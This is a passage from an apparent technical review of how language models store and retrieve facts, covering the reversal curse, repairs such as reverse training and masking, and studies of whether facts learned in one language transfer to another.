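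The memory layer has a serious drawback for entities with several names. It removes interference by giving each distinct name, in effect, its own vector, which works in this experiment because every entity has exactly one name. Wang and Sun acknowledge that it would hinder learning where synonyms exist. "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" would begin with unrelated vectors, so the layer would separate two names for the same person as well as separating Pelé from other people called Edson. Overlap between names can also be useful, and is probably part of the reason models treat "J M Coetzee" and "J. M. Coetzee" alike. A model would have to learn which overlaps to keep, and it couldn't determine this from spelling alone.

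The JEPA design also depends on knowing in advance where an entity's representation forms in the network and in the text. Wang and Sun could arrange that in artificial data, but it would be difficult with ordinary prose.

### Repairs that supply the missing direction

The most direct repair is to train the model on its text backwards as well as forwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of doing this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. Reversing the order of all the words turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which isn't much help when a question requires her name in the normal order. Other versions reverse the word order but keep names intact, or cut the text into random segments and reverse the order of the segments but not the words inside them.

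Reversing the training text worked better when names were kept whole, especially long names. In a test with artificial names, word-by-word reversal gave 95.8% accuracy on reversed facts when names had two words, but only 2.0% when they had five. Keeping names whole gave 100% accuracy at both lengths. Without any reversed text, accuracy was zero.

On Berglund's celebrities, Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters:

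| Fine-tuning text | Name the person (trained name first) | Describe the person (trained description first) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Plus reversed text, names kept whole | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Plus reversed text, random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Descriptions are long phrases, and only the random segments were likely to keep them in one piece.

Using reversed text in pretraining produced smaller gains. Given a celebrity's parent, a 1.4-billion-parameter model pretrained this way named the right celebrity 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained normally with the same amount of compute. Its average score on standard tests was slightly lower, 47.6 compared with 49.4, though it had seen only half as much distinct text.

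Training on reversed text can also teach a model to recall a name only when it is given several facts together. Golovneva and colleagues repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies, in which six facts follow the person's name. Reversing a biography while keeping the name intact puts the name after all six facts. The trained model named the person with 99% accuracy when given all six facts, but got none right from the date of birth alone.

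*Masking* supplies the missing direction in another way, by hiding some of the words and training the model to restore them. Hiding A in "A is B" requires the model to predict A from B, so many researchers expected masking to solve the problem. But Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that the blank comes before B in training, as in "___ is B", and after B in the reverse question, as in "B is ___". This leaves unexplained why practice with one should help with the other.

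Their answer, for a one-layer model that learns by masking, is that the support B gives to A is a product:

support for A from B = α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is a stored number that measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of their positions in the sentence. α is the attention weight from the blank to B, which depends on position. Training on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B). The model can then use the same number to complete "B is ___", as long as α is large enough in that sentence.

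So in this small model, two word orders share a record, but the two directions of the fact do not, because predicting B from A uses a different number, Y(B, A). Masking trains both numbers, while next-token training on "A is B" trains only one. However, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) mentions recent evidence that reversal failures persist in larger models despite masking, and lists the fragmentation of entities among the proposed reasons.

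### Teaching that two expressions mean the same person

Ma and colleagues found a repair that never shows the model the reverse fact. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples, using three kinds of statement. In plain words, these were:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The last two seem uninformative, and none of the three requires the model to go from "Bob" to "Alice". Yet when asked for Bob's wife, the model answered "Alice" about half the time. Without the extra statements, its accuracy was close to zero.

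This works because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" are two expressions for one man. The model learns that both refer to someone named Bob, and that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice. If it treats the two expressions as similar, it will also give Alice as the wife of "Bob". A fact learned under a description is then available under a name, as we would expect if the two were partially coupled.

The method is fragile, though. It scored nearly 100% when each name was a single token, about 50% with two tokens, and 10% with three. Changing the weight decay, a training setting, lowered accuracy from 55% to 12%. The model also tended to learn a shortcut from the second statement, copying whatever name came after "wife of", so it answered that Bob's wife is Bob. The method also failed with different wording: when Ma and colleagues used "The name of Alice is Alice" instead of the statement about Alice's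 husband, the model never learned the reverse fact.

### Do repaired models have one record or two?

A repaired model might have a single record of a fact that it can use in both directions, or it might have learned a second record for the reverse direction. To find out which, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared ordinary next-token training with two kinds of masking in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*.

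In the first kind of training, the model fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. Experiments with this kind mostly used BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million parameters. In the second kind, an ordinary next-token model reads a copy of a sentence with some words hidden and then writes out the full sentence. Experiments with this kind mostly used Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters. Experiments on the simplest dataset used small models trained from scratch.

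Each dataset taught the model some facts in both directions and others in the forward direction only. The test asked for the reverse of the latter. Here the *source* is the entity that comes first in the forward fact, which makes it the answer to the reverse question:

| Dataset | Example | Two-sided masking | Masked copy, then full text | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
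| Symbols | A > B | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | "femp are more dangerous than glon" | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | Daphne Barrington and her film | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Next-token training alone scored near zero. A fourth dataset, in which nonsense words form a hierarchy like "dogs are mammals", showed the same broad pattern.

The last column comes from a version of the training that hid other parts of the sentence but never the source. The models could still use the source as a clue, but they never had to predict it, and reversal disappeared completely. In a related test, Coda-Forno and colleagues hid everything except B during training. The model then couldn't produce B even when asked for it in the original order. Using a word as a clue evidently doesn't teach a model to produce that word.

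Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that reversal depends on training the model to predict the source from the target. Ma and colleagues' result suggests that this is slightly too strong. Their model was trained to produce "Alice", but never from "Bob", and it still answered half of the reverse questions. Some training in producing the source name seems necessary. Copying the name isn't enough, since Gemma's training required it to write the full sentence, including the source, but let it copy the source from the visible version.

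Masking also taught the models more than an association between two words. After learning that femp are more dangerous than glon, the repaired models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", as a model that simply linked the words might.

To look for a single record, Coda-Forno and colleagues examined activity inside the MLP layers at the point where the model produces its answer. In the lookup interpretation, this activity shows which keys the input has matched. They compared the pattern for a forward fact with the pattern for its reverse, using *cosine distance*, which is 0 when two patterns point in the same direction and grows as they diverge:

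distance(x, y) = 1 − (x·y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Across 20 facts, the patterns for a fact and its reverse were far apart, though they might have been fairly close if both directions used one record. In the models with two-sided masking, a fact's pattern was about as far from its reverse's pattern as from those of unrelated facts.

The patterns for a fact and its reverse can be far apart and still have a regular relationship, if the same step always leads from one to the other. To check for this, researchers subtracted the pattern for each reverse fact from the pattern for the forward fact, and did the same with pairs of different facts. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to recognise which differences came from true reversals. For Gemma, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For two-sided masking, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of different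 facts about the same source.

Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as evidence of two separate entries, but they are less clear about how the models organise them. When discussing the distances, they say that facts about the same source cluster more strongly with the masked-copy method, but they attribute this to two-sided masking in their discussion of the probe and their conclusion. The comparison is also weak because BERT and Gemma differ in size, design and pretraining, as well as in the type of masking.

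The internal evidence for two entries is fairly weak. Twenty facts is a small sample, and a linear probe can't detect a more complicated relationship, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge. Some distance between the two patterns is also inevitable, because one has to produce B and the other A. A shared record might involve only a few of the thousands of units in a layer, and a distance calculated over the whole layer could easily miss it.

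The fall to 0% is better evidence. If both directions used the same record, learning the forward fact should have made the reverse available, and it didn't. But this doesn't show that every transformer needs two records, and Wang and Sun's results suggest that some don't. Those results are hard to reconcile with Coda-Forno and colleagues'. Both groups trained standard next-token models on facts with one token per entity and included plenty of facts in both directions, but only Wang and Sun's models learned to reverse the rest. The studies used different numbers of entities and relations. Coda-Forno and colleagues also added random tokens around each fact, and Wang and Sun trained for an unusually long time. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

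Changing the model would give more convincing evidence of a single record. Researchers could disable the weights that supply B when the question starts from A, then check whether the model also loses the ability to get from B to A. It should keep its other facts about A, or the damage may be too broad. They could also teach a repaired model a new fact in the forward direction only, without hiding the source, and ask for it in reverse. A model with one record should succeed, but so would one that had learned to create a second record automatically. A later section covers a similar test using knowledge editing. Wang and Sun's models with one symbol per entity would make a good comparison, because they are probably the best candidates for transformers that use a single record in both directions.

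## Does a fact learned in one language become available in another?

A name in another language is one more surface form. Pelé's name in the Persian alphabet shares no tokens with the English spelling, and the rest of the question changes too. Researchers use the term *cross-lingual transfer* when a language model that learned his birthplace only from English text can still give it in response to a Persian question.

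As with two names in one language, a correct answer in both languages is weak evidence of transfer, because the model may have learned the fact twice or guessed it from the origin of a name. Languages that share an alphabet may also share the name itself, as English and French do with "France" and "Paris", so the model may have no new name to recognise. A convincing test needs facts that the model has read in only one language, with answers that are hard to guess.

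### Facts that only one Wikipedia covers

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts by comparing Wikipedias in 12 languages. They kept articles that existed in only one of the 12 in July 2023 and had at least 100 views that year. For example, the voice actor Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt, had an article only in German. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening of each article. Human annotators then checked them, removed general-knowledge questions, and corrected machine translations into the other 11 languages. This left 384 questions, each in 12 languages. The *source language* of a question is the language of its article, and the other 11 are *target languages*.

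The models had to answer from memory. The *transfer score* counts only facts that a model could recall in the source language:

transfer score = (questions right in both source and target language) / (questions right in the source language)

GPT-4o scored 67.0% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 65.0%, while the small Olmo 2 7B scored 17.2%. These scores may overstate how well facts transfer between languages, because Wikipedia is only a rough guide to what is in a model's training data. Spanish newspapers may mention Meister even if Spanish Wikipedia has no article on him.

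The models have trouble recalling facts across languages, although they read across languages very well. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a transfer score of 62.3% when it saw only the question. Naming the source language raised this to 70.0%, adding the article's title raised it to 75.8%, and supplying the source-language passage raised it to 96.0%. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly gave models two documents in different languages, only one of which contained the answer. Closed models such as GPT-5.5 used that document almost equally well whichever language the question was in.

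Models can also do worse in English than in another language. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, translated multiple-choice questions about local knowledge from Chinese, Korean and Arabic into English. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 78% of the Korean questions correctly in Korean but 68% in English. GPT-4o-mini also did worse in English on all three sets, though two open models did better in English on the Arabic questions. Machine translation may have garbled some questions, but a general weakness in languages other than English can't explain why a model would do worse in English.

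### Newer models

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues published ECLeKTic results for 20 models in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (June 2026). They argue that the transfer score confuses failure to transfer facts between languages with unreliable recall in any language. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time in every language. Its transfer score is only 50%, even though language makes no difference to its accuracy, because half of its correct answers in the source language are paired with wrong answers in the target language.

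To correct for this, they put each question to the model ten times in each language. If s(i) is the share of right answers to question i in the source language and t(i) is the average share in the target languages, their adjusted score is the number m that minimises:

Σ (t(i) − m × s(i))²

An m of 0.85 means that the model's success rate in other languages is typically about 85% of its success rate in the source language. Here are some of the results, as percentages:

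| Model | Right in source language | Transfer score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 42.7 | 44.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8 | 61.0 | 82.2 |

The comparison leaves out the strongest models now available. Bajpai and colleagues describe progress on ECLeKTic as stalled, but in one of their comparisons the median adjusted score rose from 65 for models with a knowledge cutoff before January 2025 to 75 for models with later cutoffs.

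The two rows for Gemini 2.5 Flash are the most relevant to how facts are stored. Reasoning raised the model's adjusted score by 21 points, and about 95% of that reasoning was in English, whatever the language of the question. As with aliases and descriptions, the model may have written down a more familiar form of the name before answering. Bajpai and colleagues didn't see it translate whole questions, but it reasoned about 15% longer when the question was in a target language. The score with reasoning off is therefore better evidence of how the model stores facts, and it shows a large gap between languages.

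### Names are often the obstacle

Transfer works much better between languages that share a script. In Goldman and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact it knew from German to Indonesian, but only 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. German and Indonesian are unrelated, but both use the Latin alphabet. Across Bajpai and colleagues' 20 models, the average adjusted score was 79.1 for languages with the same script and 61.7 for languages with different scripts. On a set of maths problems, the averages were almost identical (89.6 and 89.1). This suggests that the difficulty lies in recognising names, because maths problems don't require the model to identify an obscure person or place in another alphabet. *LiveCLKTBench*, a newer test built on time-sensitive facts, also found that transfer depends strongly on how distant the languages are and often works better in one direction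 than the other.

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, tested the role of names by translating ECLeKTic questions but leaving the names in the source language. This closed 60–70% of the cross-lingual gap for Gemini 2.0 models. These models could therefore often use a fact when the question was in another language, as long as it kept the name they had learned the fact under. The result counts against separate storage for each language, but it is compatible with separate storage under each name, since keeping the original name would give access to the facts stored under it.

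Piratla and colleagues also give an example that is harder to explain if models store a separate record for each name. They asked which part of the goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, a place in India. Models answered correctly in almost every language, although web pages mention Pavagadh only in Hindi, English and Korean. To answer in Hebrew or Japanese, a model has to recognise a spelling it has probably never seen. However, this example is only one question.

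Piratla and colleagues conclude that the models they tested usually have a fact in every language but are less confident of it in some. For example, when asked in Hindi when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharati was founded, Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably answered 1992, the correct year. In other languages its answers varied but centred on about the same year. To test this more broadly, they collected ten answers to each ECLeKTic question in each language, converted them to vectors and compared the averages. For about 90% of questions, the average answer in the target languages was about as close to the average source-language answer as correct answers are to each other.

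This would fit a single record that the model retrieves unreliably when given an unfamiliar name. But a model with no record of the date can also make guesses that centre on the truth. If it knows only that Kreeda Bharati is a modern Indian organisation, it might guess years on either side of 1992.

### Taking the facts out of the training text

All of these tests rely on assumptions about what the models were trained on. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled part of the training data. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and some code, then trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They mixed in some of the original data so that the model wouldn't lose what it had learned in English.

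Oji and colleagues' dataset, SIFT, contains 500 fact triples, such as (Albert Einstein, place of death, Princeton), with 25 for each of 20 relations. Of these facts, 386 are about subjects known around the world, and 114 are about people and things from the Persian-speaking world. The researchers trained several copies of the English model, each on a different version of the Persian text, with some or all of the evidence for these facts removed.

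Each copy was tested by inserting five possible answers into the same Persian sentence and checking which version the model gave the highest probability, averaging over five wordings. In the hard test, the four wrong answers were similar to the right one. If the question was about an Iranian's birthplace, for example, the wrong answers were other major Iranian cities, so the origin of the person's name didn't help much.

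| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Persian accuracy, hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 46.6% |
| Random sentences removed, but none that mention a tested subject or object | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Sentences with both subject and object removed | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| No Persian training | – | 26.0% |

Random guessing would give 20%, but the model with no Persian training scored 26.0%, so Oji and colleagues use 26.0% as the floor. Removing random text made no real difference, so the drop to 32.4% came from losing the evidence about these subjects, not from having less Persian to learn from.

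Removing only the sentences that name both subject and object left a lot of evidence behind. For example, one sentence may introduce Einstein and the next may say that he died in Princeton. The same problem matters for anyone who filters training data to keep dangerous facts out of a model.

The copy that had lost every sentence about the subjects gives the best estimate of transfer. It answered 51.6% of the 500 questions correctly in English, which is 258 facts. It also got 103 of those right in Persian:

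103 / 258 = 39.9%

Of the 242 facts that it got wrong in English, it got 59 right in Persian, or 24.4%. It had no English knowledge of these to transfer, so 24.4% is a reasonable estimate of how often it succeeds by luck or from remaining clues. If the facts it knew in English were equally easy to guess, the share x that really transferred would satisfy:

0.399 = x + (1 − x) × 0.244

This gives an x of about 0.2, so roughly a fifth of the facts that the model got right in English were available in Persian. The share is probably somewhat higher for facts it knew, since some of its 258 correct English answers were lucky guesses.

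After Persian training, the model scored 15.5 points higher in Persian on facts it got right in English than on the others. Those facts may also have been easier in general, but the gap was only 3.4 points for the model with no Persian training, which scored 27.5% on facts it got right in English and 24.1% on the others. The much larger gap after training indicates that some facts did transfer.

The transfer score was 39.9% on the hard test, but it rose to 49.9% when the wrong answers came at random from other facts with the same relation. Clues such as the origin of a name can add those 10 percentage points.

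A model trained only on the complete Persian text scored 35.0% on the hard test, compared with 46.6% for the model that had learned English first. Transfer could explain the difference, but learning English first could also have made the model better at learning from Persian text.

### Names without facts

Removing every sentence about Einstein from the Persian training text also removes the Persian spelling of his name. The model then has to recognise a name it has never seen in its Persian training, perhaps from the sounds the letters represent. A model with one shared record of each fact could easily fail this test, because nothing has taught it that the Persian name refers to Einstein.

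Oji and colleagues therefore trained another copy of the model, replacing the removed sentences with neutral ones. For each type of entity, they wrote 100 sentences that were true of every subject and revealed nothing about the tested facts. Accuracy on the hard test fell from 32.4% to 28.0%, even though one would expect familiarity with the name to help. They suggest that the model may have built a shallow, purely Persian representation of each entity, which weakened the link to what it knew from English, or that seeing the same sentences repeatedly may have lowered accuracy.

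I find the repetition more likely. The neutral sentences lowered Persian accuracy to 35.6% on facts the model had learned in English and to 19.7% on facts it hadn't. The 15.9-point gap was almost the same as before, so transfer still seems to have occurred. The drop also depended on the form of the test. When Oji and colleagues used questions and answers instead of statements, the copy trained on neutral sentences scored 2.9 points higher than the copy trained without them. Perhaps the model had learned to predict one of the stock sentences whenever a statement contained one of these names.

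### Facts about rare subjects

Transfer also depended on how often the subject appeared in the English training text. After all Persian mentions were removed, the transfer score was close to the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and 46–51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Even the highest of these scores was far below the 82% that the model reached with the complete Persian text.

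Some of this rise is an effect of guessing. If a model has learned almost nothing about a rare subject, most of its correct English answers are lucky guesses, which don't make its Persian answers more likely to be correct. The transfer score would then be low for rare subjects even if every fact the model had learned did transfer.

The same problem affects Oji and colleagues' claim that facts about Persian subjects hardly transfer. The transfer score was 25.0% for Persian subjects and 41.5% for globally known ones. But half of the Persian subjects appeared fewer than about 284 times in the English text, and the model got only 21.1% of the facts about Persian subjects right in English, which is what guessing would give. That is 24 facts, and it also got six of them right in Persian. Because the model knew almost none of the facts in English, this result can't show whether it would have transferred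 such facts had it known them.

SIFT covers one pair of languages that don't share a script, which is probably close to the worst case. The model is tiny by current standards, and it learned the two languages one after the other, whereas most multilingual models learn their languages together. Goldman and colleagues found that transfer in the Qwen 2.5 models improved quickly up to 14 billion parameters, then rose only about 7 points when size increased another fivefold. Larger models would probably do better than a fifth, but nobody has repeated the removal experiment with one.

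### Frequency and script in ordinary training

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied more languages but didn't change the training text. The researchers tested saved versions of OLMo-7B, a model trained mostly on English, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact in each language, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its object. Across all languages, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact. On its own, this result would fit a model that learns each fact separately in each language.

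For each language, Liu and colleagues found the frequency threshold that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. Many correct answers in languages other than English were about facts below this threshold, and the researchers attribute most of these answers to transfer from English. In Korean, 238 of 239 correct answers were below it. The threshold correctly predicts success or failure in Korean 80% of the time, but so would always predicting failure. Frequency in Korean text therefore explains almost nothing about which Korean answers were right.

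The model may have answered questions about rare facts correctly by transfer from English or by guessing. Its correct answers were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion, where a guess is more likely to be right. Liu and colleagues also found that the model's hidden states for a question and its English version were more similar for the rare facts it got right than for those it got wrong. This could mean that the model used its English record of the fact to answer the Korean question. But the similarity might also come from the kinds of relations these questions were about.

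Script again mattered more than the relationship between languages. Accuracy in Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet but isn't related to English, kept improving through much of training, while accuracy in Greek, a distant relative of English with its own alphabet, levelled off early. But many names are the same or nearly the same in English and other languages that use the Latin alphabet, so the model can use what it learned under the English name without linking two different names. Some of the apparent transfer between languages therefore comes from names they share.

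## What makes training produce one representation across languages, or one for each?

Oji and colleagues found that most facts learned in English didn't carry over into Persian. The two languages differ in their names, alphabets, grammar and the subjects people write about, and any of these differences could explain the result. To separate them, researchers train small models on invented languages that differ in only a few chosen ways.

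### Two invented languages with the same names

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained transformers with about 2 million parameters on facts about invented people. Each fact gave the city or year of a person's birth or death. A "language" was a set of sentence templates made of random words, with gaps for the person's name and the city or year. The two languages normally had no template words in common, but people, cities and years had the same names in both. A rough equivalent in real languages is "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" and "Alice Brown nació en Berlin".

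The training text stated some facts in both languages and others in only one. For each fact stated in only one language, the researchers left out at least one of that language's templates. They could then ask for the fact with an unused template in the same language or with the other language's templates.

Every model recalled more than 99% of facts in the language it had learned them in. In the other language, recall ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training text. Guessing would give about 3%, so even the worst models transferred a lot. Transfer also varied by type of fact. One model recalled years perfectly in the other language but made some errors on cities.

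The names were the same in both languages, so the models had already seen the string "Alice Brown" in training. If a model failed to give her birthplace, it was because the rest of the sentence was in the other language. A model can therefore store facts separately even when the entity has only one name. Because the names never changed, the experiment can't show whether a model would connect "Pelé" with "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", or with his name in Persian script.

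### Measuring how far the languages share a representation

For each fact, Blum and colleagues compared the model's hidden states just before the answer. Their *language unification score* is:

U = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

X is the set of states from sentences that express the fact in one language, and Y is the set from sentences that express it in the other. Sim is the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. Sim(X, X) compares different sentences in the same language, so it accounts for differences due to wording alone.

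Suppose two sentences stating a fact in the same language have a similarity of 0.8, and two stating it in different languages have a similarity of 0.6. The score for this fact is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If the similarity across languages were also 0.8, the score would be 1, and changing the language would make no more difference than rephrasing.

The score's correlation with recall in the other language was 0.97 across many training runs. Blum and colleagues also calculated the score from gradients, the directions in which training on each sentence would change the weights, and found a correlation of 0.94. The gradient version is more direct evidence about shared storage, because similar gradients suggest that the same weights handle both sentences.

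For a period early in training, the internal states of models that later transferred badly grouped sentences by language more than by meaning. A model that saw 8% of facts in both languages showed this pattern, while one that saw 30% did not and eventually transferred perfectly.

These correlations don't prove that similar states cause transfer. The share of facts stated in both languages also correlated strongly with transfer, and it could have raised both similarity and transfer. An untrained model also scores about 1, because its states don't yet distinguish the languages. So when Blum and colleagues used the score to pick the best version of a model, they multiplied it by accuracy within a language. This worked about as well as testing the models on a small set of questions in the other language.

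### Why a model separates two languages

Blum and colleagues propose that a model forms a separate representation for each language if it learns to tell the languages apart before it learns the facts. This is more likely when the language is *informative*, meaning that knowing it helps to predict the answer, and *extractable*, meaning that it is easy to recognise.

Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does. A model that hasn't yet learned where anyone was born can therefore predict birthplaces better from the language of the sentence alone. In the invented data, some cities and years were also more common in one language than another, by chance.

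To test whether these patterns mattered, the researchers added new people to the training text in two ways. For example, if the birth year 1911 was more common in language A, the balanced version added people born in 1911 to language B until the counts matched. The imbalanced version added the same people to language A. Neither version increased the number of facts stated in both languages, but the imbalanced one consistently gave the worst transfer. This is good evidence for a causal effect, since the two versions differed only in which language described the new people.

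Blum and colleagues made it harder for the model to recognise a language by replacing whole-word tokens with single characters. A single word is enough to identify a language if the two have no words in common, but a single letter usually isn't. Transfer between the languages improved, then got worse when they wrote one language in lower case and the other in capitals, which made the languages easy to distinguish again. More templates per language also improved transfer, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

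This account would explain why script matters so much in real languages. A model can recognise Greek from any one of its letters, which may be why Greek levelled off so early in Liu and colleagues' study. Blum and colleagues also tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For facts from English sources, consistency between English and another language correlated with the share of tokens the two languages had in common (0.69 on average), though shared names may again account for part of this correlation. For facts from Chinese and Japanese sources, token overlap explained less than 1% of the variation.

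### When the names differ too

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, made a second copy of English that differs from the original only in its tokens. They renumbered each token t as t + V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. The two copies have the same grammar, but the model starts with no sign that a token in one corresponds to a token in the other, including the tokens in names.

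The researchers added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language, from never to 1,000 times, and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy in A = α + β(A) × N(A) + β(B) × N(B)

Here N(A) and N(B) are the numbers of times the fact appeared in languages A and B. The ratio β(B) / β(A) measures how much one appearance in B helps the model answer in A, compared with one appearance in A itself. A score of 100% means that the two are equally useful, and 0% means that reading the fact in B doesn't help at all. Gaber and colleagues averaged the scores for the two directions:

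| Languages | 360 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English and its copy | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| English and its copy, half of each token's vector shared | 82.7% | – |
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| English and Arabic, with Arabic words replaced by English ones | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% | – |
| English and Russian, with Russian words replaced by English ones | 23.3% | – |

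The small negative scores are noise around zero. Learning a fact in one copy of English therefore didn't help the model with that fact in the other, even at 7 billion parameters. The two sets of token vectors had a similar overall structure, but the vectors for matching tokens weren't aligned.

Sharing 20% of each token's vector raised the score to only 8.6%, while sharing half raised it to 82.7%. When matching tokens started with identical vectors that could then change, the score was 78.6%. Training thus tends to make the vectors of matching tokens diverge, even when they start out identical.

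Informativeness does not easily explain the result with the copies of English. Both copies used text from the same source, so knowing which copy a sentence came from did not help predict which companies sell bicycles, yet the model shared nothing between them. However, the copy does indicate which half of the vocabulary comes next, and that may be enough reason for the model to keep track of it.

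Replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary, while keeping Arabic word order and grammar, raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6%. The score was only 3.0% with a shuffled dictionary and −0.3% when the Arabic words were spelled in Latin letters. Sharing an alphabet is therefore not enough, and the tokens must also share meanings. Names may explain part of the large remaining gap. The name "Cultramive" is unlikely to be in the dictionary, so its spelling in the converted Arabic would still differ from the English one.

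Even the worst of Blum and colleagues' models transferred 40% of facts, whereas transfer between the copies of English was about zero. The shared names are an obvious explanation, and it fits the earlier finding that keeping names in their original language closed most of the gap for Gemini. But the two studies also differ in model size, training text and type of question, and neither tested the effect of changing only the names.

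The equal mix of languages may also make Gaber and colleagues' results look worse than those of ordinary models. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) reports that models shared little between cloned languages in a balanced mix, but more when one language dominated, as English does in the training data of most large models. The link between imbalance and shared representations was less clear for English and French.

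### Language-neutral features in large models

Studies of larger models seem to support sharing much more strongly. For Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language, and they led to a feature for largeness, which other features then turned into a word in the right language. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. So the model was using these shared features to produce its answers.

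*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the task with six words in nine languages and examines individual neurons. Some neurons, mostly in the early and middle layers, tracked the word's meaning regardless of language. Others tracked the language and were most common in the final layers.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) found that concepts shared across languages can form early in training. They swapped hidden states between translation prompts in 26 saved versions of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. For example, they averaged the states for "mill" from several language pairs, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, and inserted the average while the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model wrote "moulin", the French for "mill", the states must have carried a meaning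 the model could express in French. From early in training, inserting the average produced the intended word about as often as asking for it directly, or more often, for most language pairs. It failed more often for rare words.

These shared concepts still depend partly on which languages a model learns. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares 40 models and finds that learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts, such as "wedding dress". Different second languages can move the same concept in opposite directions.

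Anthropic suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another, but none of these experiments tested this. The words for "small" and "large" are common in every language Claude reads, so the model had plenty of chances to learn that they are opposites in each.

Even if a model represents "place of birth" identically in English and Persian, it still has to connect the two spellings of Pelé's name to recall in Persian a birthplace it learned in English. It can learn what "born in" means from millions of sentences about other people, but it has to learn each name individually, and most names are rare.

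von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, show that representations can become more similar without better transfer. They trained 39 models with a billion parameters each and varied how many languages the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, had to cover. A tokenizer built for five languages has more room for whole German or Arabic words than one built for 419. Using it made translations of the same sentence much more similar in the early and middle layers. But adding English to the training text helped the models predict text in the other language no more than before. Each tokenizer's average effect was within half a percentage point of the overall average.

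That measure covers all kinds of text, however, and facts are only a small part of what makes text predictable. Von Rad and colleagues also tested facts directly by switching off neurons. For a fact that a model knew in both English and German, they found the 100 MLP neurons that contributed most to the English answer and the 100 that contributed most to the German one. They then measured how much the German answer suffered when they switched off each set:

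transfer rate = (d(cross) − b(cross)) / (d(own) − b(own))

Here d(cross) is the drop in the log-probability of the German answer after switching off the English neurons, and d(own) is the drop after switching off the German ones. Each b is the drop after switching off the neurons for a different fact, and subtracting it removes the effect of general damage. If the drops were 1.2 and 2.2, and both baselines were 0.2, the rate would be (1.2 - 0.2) / (2.2 - 0.2) = 0.5. The English neurons would then matter half as much to the German answer as the German neurons do.

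The better tokenizer raised this rate. This result is some of the most direct evidence here that languages can share part of a record, because the experiment tests which neurons an answer depends on and excludes answers spelled the same in both languages. But it only covers facts the model could recall in both languages. A model might share neurons for those facts and still be unable to recall in one language what it had read only in the other.

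### Does limited capacity force models to share?

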